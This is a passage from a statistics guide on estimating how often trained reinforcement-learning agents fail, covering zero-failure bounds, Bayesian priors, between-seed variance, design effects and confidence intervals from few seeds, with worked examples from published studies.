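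The choice of interval depends on whether 95% coverage should hold on average or for every possible true rate. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% and found that nominal 95% Wald intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 data points. Rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that average, so it hides much of the poor coverage at low rates. Someone who has to approve a particular agent has good reason to want coverage guaranteed at that agent's true rate, and only Clopper–Pearson guarantees this. Wilson is a sensible default for routine reports. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), both about testing software agents, adopted it because the Wald interval shrinks to zero width when the observed rate is zero.

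### When no episode fails

An evaluation without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* safe episodes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has no failures in *n* independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. It gives an upper bound of 0.6% for no failures in 500 episodes and 7.5% for the 40 safe runs reported in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*.

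The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended using it when there are more than 30 patients, as a warning to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or even a complication.

The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts all of the 5% error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.74% for 500 episodes. The one-sided bound makes more sense here, because an interval that starts at zero can't lie above the true failure rate. The two limits differ more when there are few trials. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The one-sided limit on the failure rate would be about 14%.

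Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 3% of the time takes about 100 episodes without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000. If the agent fails even once in those episodes, more are needed.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds as an acceptance test for agents bought from outside suppliers. They trained one agent per method and task, with a single seed, and ran every agent for 10,000 episodes under each set of conditions. An episode failed if the agent did not complete its task or if its total cost exceeded 100. An agent passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

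On a task where a simulated robot moves to a goal, one agent failed in 2.87% of episodes. It passed because the upper bound on its failure rate, 3.28%, was below the limit. An agent trained by the same method to drive a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, which was also below the limit, but it was rejected because its upper bound of 5.10% was above the limit.

GS and colleagues tested each agent at nine levels of noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine results together, so they divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine. In a single test at 90% confidence, the car would have passed, with an upper bound of about 4.9%.

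They also calculated the smallest evaluation that could show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence in a single test:

| Failures | Minimum episodes | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer an agent's failure rate is to the limit, the more episodes it needs. These episode counts are minimums, because an agent whose true rate is below the limit can still fail the test by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would have only about a two-in-three chance of passing with 306 episodes.

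GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with a small evaluation and adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This is risky if testers apply the same bounds at every stage, because each bound is valid only for a number of episodes fixed in advance. For example, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 5% has a 10% chance of passing by completing 45 episodes without a failure, as intended. If testers then give it a second chance at 77 episodes (one failure allowed) and a third at 105 (two allowed), its total chance of passing rises to about 18%. Testers who want to check results as they come in should use a method designed for repeated checks, or use the early results only to decide whether to start a fresh evaluation.

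### What a prior adds

Bayesian intervals are becoming common in robotics. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for instance, plots the full posterior for each robot's success rate, starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The prior makes little difference when there are plenty of failures, but it can determine the result when there are none.

The table gives 95% upper bounds for three priors. The last prior could describe the beliefs of someone who knows that earlier agents failed about 3% of the time and gives this knowledge as much weight as 100 episodes.

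| Prior | Imaginary data | 0 failures in 500 | 15 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | half a failure in 1 episode | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 failure in 2 episodes | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Earlier agents, Beta(3, 97) | 3 failures in 100 episodes | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The bounds are within half a percentage point of each other with 15 failures, but with no failures the highest is nearly three times the lowest. Even the Jeffreys and uniform priors give noticeably different bounds, although people use both to express ignorance.

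Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when no events have been observed, so people should use one that reflects what they know. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical imaging caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on this figure gives an upper bound of 0.11%.

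Most of that reduction comes from the prior. Before any patient received the new substance, the prior already put a 95% probability on a risk below 0.75%, which is less than half the rule-of-three bound after 167 patients. Using evidence from the old substance in this way is sensible if the new one is like it. For a newly trained agent, however, the similarity to earlier agents may be in doubt. A developer who reports such a bound should therefore also report the prior and the bound that a uniform prior would give.

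Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper bound in further calculations. In their example, a newborn tested positive on a blood test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that the baby has the disorder is 5.3% if the false-positive rate is set to the average of their posterior, but only 1.8% if it is set to the rule-of-three bound, so the cautious bound makes the result look less worrying. Likewise, anyone estimating the expected number of failures in deployment should use the average of the posterior, not its upper bound.

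### Two failures in a hundred trials

All of these methods assume that episodes are independent. GS and colleagues make simulated episodes independent by resetting the simulator before each one, with a new random starting state and new random noise. *Physical AI* points out that this is harder with physical trials, which can share equipment, an operator or a long period of continuous running. Reusing test conditions also makes trials less independent. If a robot handles ten unfamiliar objects ten times each, the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects in general is closer to ten than to a hundred.

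A laser experiment from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether trials were independent. In *Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator*, Sankar, Houard and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to tune a laser that feeds a microscopic ring on a chip. When the laser is tuned correctly, the ring turns its single frequency into a comb of evenly spaced frequencies. A trial succeeded if the controller reached this state and a conventional control loop then held it for ten seconds. Failing a trial meant missing this goal rather than crossing a safety threshold, but the same statistics apply.

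The controller succeeded in 98 of 100 trials. Sankar and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 93.0% to 99.4% for the success rate, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6% to 7.0%. Even if the trials were independent, 100 are too few to distinguish a controller that fails once in 150 attempts from one that fails once in 15.

The trials came in two runs of 50, a few minutes apart, and both failures occurred between trials 31 and 48 of the first run. On its own, this is weak evidence of a common cause, because two failures falling at random among 100 trials would be at least this close together about 31% of the time. But a simpler tuning method, tested in the same way, also had a cluster of failures between trials 31 and 48 of its first run. Two random failures would both land in that stretch only 3% of the time. Sankar and colleagues say they cannot rule out a temporary disturbance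 in the laboratory, although this would explain both clusters only if the two methods ran at around the same time.

If a disturbance did cause both failures, the interval of 0.6% to 7.0% is too narrow. The failure rate would then depend mainly on how often such disturbances happen, and the experiment would have recorded only one. Running another hundred trials straight afterwards would add little information, so it would be much better to spread them over several days.

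The controller also started the test untrained and kept learning throughout, so the interval describes its average failure rate while it was learning, not the failure rate of a finished agent. Its failure rate by the end could have been lower, and measuring that would require new trials with learning switched off. The learning doesn't make the interval too narrow, because a failure rate that varies between otherwise independent trials slightly reduces the variance of the count.

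## How failure rates differ between training runs

In the invented example, the five agents failed in 2%, 0%, 9%, 1% and 3% of their episodes. Pooling all 500 episodes as if they came from one agent ignores these differences. A new agent trained by the same method could turn out like seed 2 (0%) or seed 3 (9%), so the 3.0% average is a less reliable estimate of its failure rate than it would be if the 500 episodes were independent.

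### Two sources of variance

Here *k* is the number of seeds and *m* is the number of episodes per seed (earlier, these letters stood for failures and mean overshoot). Suppose that a training method would produce agents with an average true failure rate of *p* if researchers repeated the training forever. The observed failure rate of one agent can differ from *p* for two reasons:

- The agent's own true rate differs from the average. The variance of the true rates across seeds is the between-seed variance, *B*.
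- The evaluation has a limited number of episodes. If an agent's true rate is *r*, the outcome of one episode has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*). The average of this over all seeds is the within-seed variance, *W*. Averaging the outcomes of *m* episodes reduces it to *W*/*m*.

The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to *B* + *W*/*m*. Averaging over *k* independently trained agents divides the sum by *k*:

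variance of the estimated failure rate = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

Extra seeds reduce both terms, but extra episodes per seed reduce only the second.

Researchers can estimate *B* and *W* from an ordinary table of results. For the invented example, in squared percentage points:

1. The five failure percentages differ from their average by −1, −3, 6, −2 and 0. The squares add up to 50, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of seeds) gives a variance of 12.5. This is an estimate of *B* + *W*/*m*.
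2. The average of *r*(1 − *r*) over the five agents, using their observed rates and dividing by *m* − 1, gives 2.8 as an estimate of *W*/*m*.
3. The difference, 9.7, is an estimate of *B*. Its square root is 3.1, so the true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points.

The standard error of the average is √(12.5/5), or 1.58 points, about twice the 0.76 points that the simple formula gave. Even running unlimited episodes with the same five agents would reduce it only to √(9.7/5), or about 1.39 points. Training five more agents and evaluating each for 100 episodes would reduce it to about 1.12 points.

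All of this concerns the training method. For the average failure rate of these five agents alone, the standard error is about 0.75 points.

### The design effect

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, because members of a household tend to give similar answers. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" for the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent.

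To calculate it, we first need the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between seeds:

*ρ* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes run with the same agent. If all *km* episodes were independent, the variance of the estimated failure rate would be (*B* + *W*)/(*km*). Dividing the actual variance by this gives

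design effect = (*mB* + *W*) / (*B* + *W*) = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

When each outcome is either "failed" or "safe", *B* + *W* equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 291 squared points in the example. The intraclass correlation is therefore 9.7/291, or about 0.033. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.033, or about 4.3. The effective sample size is 500/4.3, so the 500 episodes are equivalent to about 116 independent ones.

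Comparing two variances gives the same answer more quickly. The numbers of failures per agent (2, 0, 9, 1 and 3) have a variance of 12.5. If the agents all had the same failure rate, the binomial formula would give a variance of 100 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.9. The ratio is again 4.3. A spread this wide would occur less than 1% of the time if the agents had the same failure rate.

For rare failures, the design effect is roughly

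1 + (expected failures per seed) × (*B*/*p*²)

The ratio *B*/*p*² is the square of the relative spread (the standard deviation of the true failure rates divided by their average). In the example, each seed has three expected failures and the relative spread is about 1, so the design effect is about 4. With the same relative spread but a failure rate of 0.03%, 100 episodes per seed would produce only 0.03 expected failures per seed and a design effect of 1.03. Differences between seeds would then add almost nothing to the uncertainty, because nearly all of it would come from having so few failures. These differences start to matter once a typical agent fails about once or more during its evaluation.

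Five seeds are enough to show that the design effect is a problem in the example, but too few to measure it accurately. Without seed 3, the estimate would fall from 4.3 to 1.1, and the remaining 400 episodes would look almost independent. A team that happened not to train the bad agent would have no reason to suspect that such agents exist.

### Twenty policies for one reactor

Measuring how much real agents differ requires many seeds and many episodes per seed. An older study of a simulated chemical reactor has both. In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) trained 20 policies by the same method to control the reactor by adjusting its coolant temperature. The reactor had to stay between 345 and 355 kelvin. An episode counted as failed if the reactor reached a combination of temperature and chemical concentration from which no control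 action could prevent it from eventually leaving its limits.

Each policy ran for 10,000 evaluation episodes of 200 steps. The table lists all 20 failure percentages in their original order, in groups of five.

| Training runs | Failure percentages | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7.91, 5.79, 3.41, 12.48, 2.25 | 6.4 |
| 6–10 | 12.01, 3.76, 4.21, 13.37, 4.39 | 7.5 |
| 11–15 | 8.14, 13.90, 13.88, 10.78, 12.92 | 11.9 |
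| 16–20 | 12.85, 12.94, 0.02, 7.44, 6.04 | 7.9 |

The average failure rate is 8.42%, but the best policy failed in only 2 of its 10,000 episodes and the worst in 1,390. A team that trained only five policies could have reported 6.4% or 11.9% for the same method, depending on which five it got.

Almost none of this spread is due to chance in the evaluation. The variance of the 20 percentages is 20.15 squared points. With 10,000 episodes per policy, *W*/*m* is only 0.08, so the between-seed variance is about 20.1, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The intraclass correlation is 0.026, slightly lower than in the invented example, but the design effect is about 261 because each policy ran for so many episodes. The 200,000 episodes therefore provide only as much information about the training method as about 770 independent ones.

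The standard error of the average is 1.0 percentage point. Treating all the episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 percentage points and an interval of 8.3% to 8.5%. Hardly any of the groups of five in the table would have averages near that interval.

Eight of the policies failed in 12% to 14% of episodes, and most of the others failed in 2% to 8%. The average of 8.42% is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate of a single training run. The reason for this pattern isn't clear.

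Someone who needs only one good controller can benefit from these differences by choosing the best policy from several runs. Bo and colleagues also trained policies for five times as long, which reduced the average failure percentage to 4.84%, but picking the best of the original 20 would have achieved 0.02%. When evaluations are short, the agent with the fewest failures may simply have been lucky. With 10,000 episodes per policy, though, the gap between 0.02% and 2.25% is too large to be due to luck.

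These figures show that changing only the random numbers used in training can change a failure rate by a factor of several hundred. They come from one small simulated reactor, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents trained by current methods fail.

### A history of too few seeds

Results from only a few training runs can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents to run in a simulator, using the same method and settings but different random seeds. They split the agents into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward during training. The two curves were so far apart that they looked like the results of different methods, and a statistical test gave *p* = 0.0016. That value probably overstates how unusual the gap was, since there are 126 ways to split ten agents into two groups of five,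 and some of those splits will show a large gap.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, similarly found a significant difference in reward between "Algo1" and "Algo2", two labels for the same algorithm, each run with five seeds. To find out how often this happens, they trained 42 agents by one method and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With groups of five, one common test gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice its nominal error rate.

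In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers still typically used only 3 to 10 runs, mainly because training takes so much computing. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games could take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. To measure how so few runs affect the results, they trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 games and drew smaller sets of runs from the total. They estimated that the usual summary, the median score across games, requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

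Since few teams can do that, they recommended reporting intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing typical performance but summarizes failures poorly. Dropping the best and worst agents in the invented example would remove seed 3, which had nine failures, and lower the failure percentage from 3% to 2%.

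Faster simulators have since made larger experiments practical. For their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. Half the width of the 95% confidence interval around the average final score fell from about 90% of that average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten in their main experiments. But the number needed depends heavily on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks and about 30% on three harder ones. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

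Some of the early narrowing probably comes from how such intervals are calculated. Going from two seeds to five reduces the standard error by only 37% if the spread between agents stays the same. But an interval based on two seeds is also wider because the spread is almost unknown, and this extra width shrinks quickly as seeds are added.

Chance agreement between three seeds was misleading on two tasks, Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, and Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block. The intervals were narrow, so a researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have told from them that the agreement was due to chance.

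CRAX's percentages describe average rewards and costs, and failure rates can be harder to estimate precisely. The reactor policies' failure rates had a relative spread of 53%. With that much variation, a standard 95% interval would extend about 66% of the average in each direction for five seeds and 25% for twenty. From five seeds, a reader could conclude little more than that the average is probably between 3% and 14%.

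### When a seed effect is something else

Agents' results can differ for reasons other than their seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* tried to separate these reasons by testing some of its robot-arm policies twice. In 12 pairs of tests, the same policy attempted the same ten placements of a ball both times, and the number of successes changed by two on average, which is about what chance alone would produce.

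The study also divided the variance between blocks of ten episodes by the variance expected if the episodes were independent, which is another way to estimate the design effect. Across agents trained with different seeds, this ratio was 1.3 to 1.6 for three of the four main training methods, too close to 1 to rule out chance, and 3.0 for the fourth, Diffusion Policy. But the ratio was also 2.2 across repeat tests of the same Diffusion Policy agents. One agent succeeded in 7 of 10 episodes and then, six days later, in only 2 of 10. At least some of the apparent difference between seeds may therefore be a difference between test sessions, perhaps because of lighting or small changes in equipment.

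The recordings suggest that agents trained with a method called SmolVLA had different failure rates because some of them often failed to start moving. The human demonstrations began with a few seconds in which the arm stood still, and the agents may have learned to copy this. With the most training data, the four agents failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten episodes. When the arm did start, their success rates were similar. The fix may be to trim the demonstrations, which worked for Diffusion Policy in the same study, instead of training more agents and averaging their results.

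### Separating seeds, maps and noise

Simulated tests avoid changes in lighting and equipment, but some simulated situations are harder than others. Researchers usually test every agent on the same set of situations, such as the same obstacle layouts or simulated patients. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much of the variation comes from the agents, the situations and chance.

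The experiment used XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of a 7 × 7 grid and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca compared two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier steps and one without. Each was trained with the same 30 seeds, giving 60 runs, and every trained agent played the same 64 test maps. Each agent then played the maps three more times with the same weights but new random numbers for choosing actions. A failure here means not picking up the ball in time, so the failure rates, 16% with memory and 41% without, are far higher than in most safety evaluations. The method of separating the sources of variation works for any outcome.

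It treats the result of each episode as a sum of five parts:

result = overall average + seed effect + map effect + seed-and-map effect + noise

The seed effect makes an agent better or worse on every map, and the map effect makes a map easier or harder for every agent. The seed-and-map effect covers agents that do unusually well or badly on particular maps. Noise is the variation in results when the same agent plays the same map again. This is called a crossed model because every agent plays every map.

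The repeat plays make it possible to separate the sources of variance. Differences between plays by the same agent on the same map can only be noise. After subtracting the noise, any remaining differences in which maps are hard for each agent are due to the seed-and-map effect. Differences between the agents' averages beyond what noise and the seed-and-map effect would produce are due to the seed effect. The same calculation on the averages for each map gives the map effect. If a subtraction gives a negative variance, Reveron-Fonseca reports zero.

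The table below gives the results for agents without memory. The last column is each source's contribution to the variance between agents' scores when every agent plays each of the 64 maps once.

| Source | Variance for one episode | Variance between agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0 (same maps for all) |
| Seed and map together | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |

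In a single episode, the training seed is by far the least important source of variation in scores. Averaging over 64 maps removes most of the noise but none of the seed's effect, so the seed becomes the largest source of variation between agents' scores. Noise still accounts for 37% of that variation, and for 16% among agents with memory.

### When more seeds, maps or plays help

With *k* seeds, *M* maps and *r* plays of each map, the variance of a method's average score is

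seed/*k* + (seed and map)/(*kM*) + noise/(*kMr*) + map/*M*

where each word stands for that source's variance. The last term applies only to claims about new maps. On a fixed set of maps, it is the same for every method and cancels out in a comparison.

Extra plays reduce only the noise term. Extra seeds reduce the first three terms, but only extra maps can reduce the last one. With 64 maps, the map term alone gives the memory-free agents' average a margin of error of more than seven percentage points. Estimating their success rate on new maps to within five points would take at least 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds. A safety evaluation would have the same problem if it trained dozens of agents but tested them all on the same few road layouts.

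How much of the variation comes from seeds and how much from noise also depends on how researchers summarize the results. One popular summary is a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent has learned the task. In this experiment, an agent counted as having learned the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 validation maps at two consecutive checks during training. Of the 30 agents with memory, 26 met this criterion, and none of those without memory did.

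For the agents with memory, noise accounted for 76% of the variance in these verdicts by a rough estimate, and the data don't rule out that it accounted for all of it. Replaying the saved versions of each agent with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents. An agent whose true success rate is near 75% can easily score above or below the threshold, so a verdict discards most of the information in the score. The same applies to safety verdicts. If an agent is "safe" when its measured failure rate is below 3%, agents with true rates of 2.5% and 3.5% will often change labels from one evaluation to the next.

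Because of this noise, detecting a 10-point difference between the two kinds of network would take 93 seeds each using the share of agents that earned a "yes", compared with about 11 using final success rates. Playing each map three times instead of once would cut the 93 to 46 but the 11 only to 9, because more plays help most when noise causes most of the variation.

These numbers apply to one small task, one training method and small networks. The procedure is easier to use elsewhere. It involves training a few agents, evaluating each one several times, and using the estimated variances to decide whether the main experiment needs more agents or more evaluations of each.

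### Dividing a budget between seeds and episodes

Training an agent usually costs far more than running it for one episode. Suppose training costs *T*, each evaluation episode costs *E*, and the total budget is *C*. Each seed then costs *T* + *mE*, so the budget pays for *k* = *C*/(*T* + *mE*) seeds. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (*B* + *W*/*m*) × (*T* + *mE*) / *C*

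Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms:

*BT* + *WE* + *mBE* + *WT*/*m*

The first two don't depend on *m*. The third grows with *m*, because episodes use up money that could have paid for seeds. The fourth shrinks with *m*, because each agent's failure rate becomes more precise. The product of the third and fourth terms is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens when

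*m* = √((*T*/*E*) × (*W*/*B*))

The best number of episodes per seed therefore depends on two ratios, not on the size of the budget. A larger budget should go toward more seeds, each with the same number of episodes.

In the invented example, *W*/*B* is about 29. If training one agent takes the same resources as running 10,000 episodes, the best number of episodes per agent is √(10,000 × 29), or about 540. The table compares ways to use a budget equivalent to about 200,000 episodes.

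| Episodes per seed | Seeds | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.79 |
| 540 | 19 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 16 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.98 |

Using 100 to 2,500 episodes per seed gives a result within about 10% of the best, so a rough guess at the two ratios is enough.

The formula can also help improve a study that has already begun. Evaluating each of the five agents for 540 episodes instead of 100 would reduce the standard error from 1.58 to 1.43 points and increase total compute by only 4%. Training a sixth agent and evaluating it for 100 episodes would reduce the standard error to 1.44 points but increase compute by 20%. After the longer evaluations, adding more episodes would reduce the error very little, so any substantial further improvement would require training agents on more seeds.

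For small simulated tasks, training an agent can realistically take about as long as running 10,000 episodes. Reveron-Fonseca trained a memory-free agent in 4.7 minutes on a laptop, and replaying its saved versions for about 2,200 episodes in all took about one minute. With this training time and the variances in the table above, the formula gives about 650 episodes per agent, ten times the 64 in a single evaluation.

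Reveron-Fonseca notes that playing each map three times lowers the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap in final success "only slightly", from 43 to 36. But the extra plays reduce the number of training runs needed by 16% and add only about 1% to the resources used for each agent. They are well worth including, even though seeds are the main source of variation.

The reactor study had the opposite imbalance. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes and then ran for another 10,000 in the evaluation. If training and evaluation episodes use equal resources, about 610 evaluation episodes per policy would have been best for estimating the method's average. The same total resources would then have covered 37 policies instead of 20, reducing the standard error from 1.0 to 0.76 points.

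But Bo and colleagues would have learned much less about their best policy. With 610 episodes, a policy that fails 0.02% of the time would most likely have had no failures, and the rule of three could only have shown that its failure rate was below about 0.5%. The formula is for estimating the average failure rate of a training method. Anyone deciding whether to approve one particular agent should run all the evaluation episodes on that agent.

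The balance also changes when testing takes more resources relative to training. If researchers train robots in simulation but test them on real hardware, a training run may take only as many resources as 100 test episodes. In the invented example, the best number of episodes per seed would then fall from 540 to 54.

### Planning before the spread is known

To use the formula, researchers need to estimate the between-seed variance before training the agents. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in trials that assign whole clinics or therapy groups to a treatment, because patients in the same group tend to have similar results.

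One option is a small pilot experiment, but its estimate may be badly wrong. Colas and colleagues calculated that a moderately unlucky pilot with five seeds could suggest that a comparison needs 7 seeds per method when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 seeds for the pilot, more than most complete studies use. Another option is to update the plan using early results. The review *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes this approach for medical trials, but warns that nobody knows how early the estimated intraclass correlation is stable enough to use.

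A more cautious approach is to plan for the worst plausible case. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* does this for trials in which one treatment takes place in groups and the other does not. It takes a plausible range for the intraclass correlation and uses the design that would work best at the top of that range. For reinforcement learning, that means assuming large differences between agents and using more seeds with fewer episodes each. This wastes some money on training if the agents turn out to be alike, but a plan that wrongly assumes they are alike may never include an agent like seed 3.

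## Confidence intervals from a handful of seeds

Someone who plans to deploy the five agents in the invented example needs a different confidence interval from someone who plans to train a new agent.

The Wilson interval on the pooled count, 1.8% to 4.9%, is suitable for the average failure rate of the five agents themselves. A team that will deploy only one of them should compute the interval from that agent's own episodes. For seed 3, with 9 failures in 100 episodes, the Wilson interval is 4.8% to 16.2%.

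Evaluations of a training method usually estimate the average failure rate over all the agents it could produce, which is also the probability that a newly trained agent fails in a single new episode. The pooled interval is too narrow for this average.

### The t interval

The simplest remedy is to treat each agent's failure percentage as one observation. The five percentages average 3.0, with a standard error of 1.58. Five observations give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the t interval uses a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. The multiplier is 2.78 for five seeds, 4.30 for three and 2.09 for twenty. The 95% interval is therefore 3.0 ± 2.78 × 1.58, or −1.4% to 7.4%.

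A t interval for the failure rate can extend below zero, even though a negative rate is impossible. Reporting the lower end as zero would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the t interval assumes agents' failure rates are spread symmetrically around their average. When the average is close to zero, most agents' rates are just below it and a few may be far above it.

The 20 reactor policies, which failed in 8.42% of episodes on average, allow a rough check. The table treats each group of five as a complete study.

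| Training runs | Average | 95% t interval | Contains 8.42%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6.4% | 1.3% to 11.4% | yes |
| 6–10 | 7.5% | 1.7% to 13.4% | yes |
| 11–15 | 11.9% | 8.9% to 15.0% | no |
| 16–20 | 7.9% | 1.2% to 14.5% | yes |

One of the four t intervals misses, which is compatible with 95% coverage. It comes from the group whose policies agreed best with each other. The pooled intervals would extend only about 0.2 to 0.3 points either side, and all of them would miss.

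The t interval is less reliable when a method occasionally produces a bad agent. Suppose nine in ten seeds produce an agent that fails 1% of the time, and one in ten produces an agent that fails 21% of the time, so the method's average failure rate is 3%. A group of five seeds contains no bad agent 59% of the time. The measured failure rates in such a group cluster around 1%, and with 100 episodes per agent the t interval usually ends below 3%. Overall, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about half the time.

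A wider version of the t interval covers the failure rate of one new agent, which varies more than the average does. Adding the between-seed variance to the squared standard error gives 9.7 + 2.5 = 12.2 squared points, so the range becomes 3.0 ± 9.7, or roughly 0% to 13%, since a rate can't be negative. This is called a prediction interval, and medical statisticians use it for the result of a new study. CRAN's software guide *single rate* warns that estimates of between-group variation may not be meaningful when there are few groups.

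### The bootstrap

The bootstrap assumes no particular shape for the spread. A computer draws five agents at random from the five in the study, allowing repeats, and averages their failure percentages. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. In the example, the range is 0.8% to 6.2%, which looks better than the t interval because it has no negative values.

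The bootstrap interval is also narrower because it resamples so few agents, which understates the uncertainty. With five seeds there are only 126 different sets of agents to draw, and with three seeds only 10. No draw can include an agent worse than the worst in the study, and with five seeds about a third of the draws leave out seed 3.

With three seeds, the method's "95%" interval is just the range from the lowest observed percentage to the highest. The computer draws the lowest agent all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the highest with the same probability. Both exceed the 2.5% that the interval excludes at each end. Even if agents' rates are spread symmetrically around the average, all three will fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the coverage is 75%. If no agent fails during the evaluation, every draw averages zero and the interval has no width.

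More seeds reduce these problems. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) used bootstrap intervals over 50 seeds, which allow about 5 × 10²⁸ distinct resamples. The quantity being measured was also far from zero, since the standard method used for comparison stayed in the wrong phase of a simulated treatment in 58% of episodes.

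### Wilson intervals on the effective sample size

Survey statisticians prefer to use an interval designed for proportions, but with a smaller sample size. The 500 episodes in the example carry about as much information as 116 independent ones, and 3% of 116 is 3.5 failures. The Wilson formula works with fractional counts and gives an interval of 1.1% to 7.9%. This interval cannot go below zero, and it extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should for a low rate.

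It treats the effective sample size as known, but five seeds give a very poor estimate of it. If agents' rates followed a bell curve, a variance of 12.5 among five of them would be compatible with a true variance from about 4.5 to 103. The design effect could then be anything from 1.5 to 35, and the effective sample size from 14 to 320.

Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed a correction for this in the 1990s. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998), they modified exact binomial intervals for use with survey data, and applied them to rates of HIV infection and cocaine use. Their correction multiplies the effective sample size by

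(*t* for *n* − 1 degrees of freedom / *t* for *d* degrees of freedom)²

where *n* is the number of observations and *d* is the number of clusters minus the number of strata (separately sampled parts of the population). Five seeds from one method are five clusters in one stratum, so *d* is 4. The factor is (1.96/2.78)², or about 0.50, which halves the effective sample size to 58. The Wilson interval becomes 0.8% to 11.0%. The Clopper–Pearson version, which Korn and Graubard recommended, is 0.3% to 11.2%.

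The correction removes about 80% of the effective sample size with three seeds, but only about 12% with twenty.

The correction also helps when bad agents are rare. Suppose all five agents happen to be ordinary and together fail in five of 500 episodes, with an estimated design effect of 1. The uncorrected Wilson interval ends at 2.3%, below the true failure rate of 3%, while the corrected interval ends at 3.2% and includes it.

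### Modelling the spread between agents

Another approach is to model how failure rates vary between agents trained with different seeds. The beta-binomial model assumes that each agent's true failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution and that its episodes then fail independently at that rate. The model has two unknowns, the average rate and the spread of rates around it.

*A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* (Saha, Miller and Wang, 2015) compares 15 ways to obtain an interval, including profile likelihood. For each candidate average, profile likelihood finds the spread that makes the observed failure counts most probable. The interval contains every candidate for which that probability is at least about 15% of the highest achievable for any average. In the example, the interval is 1.1% to 10.5%.

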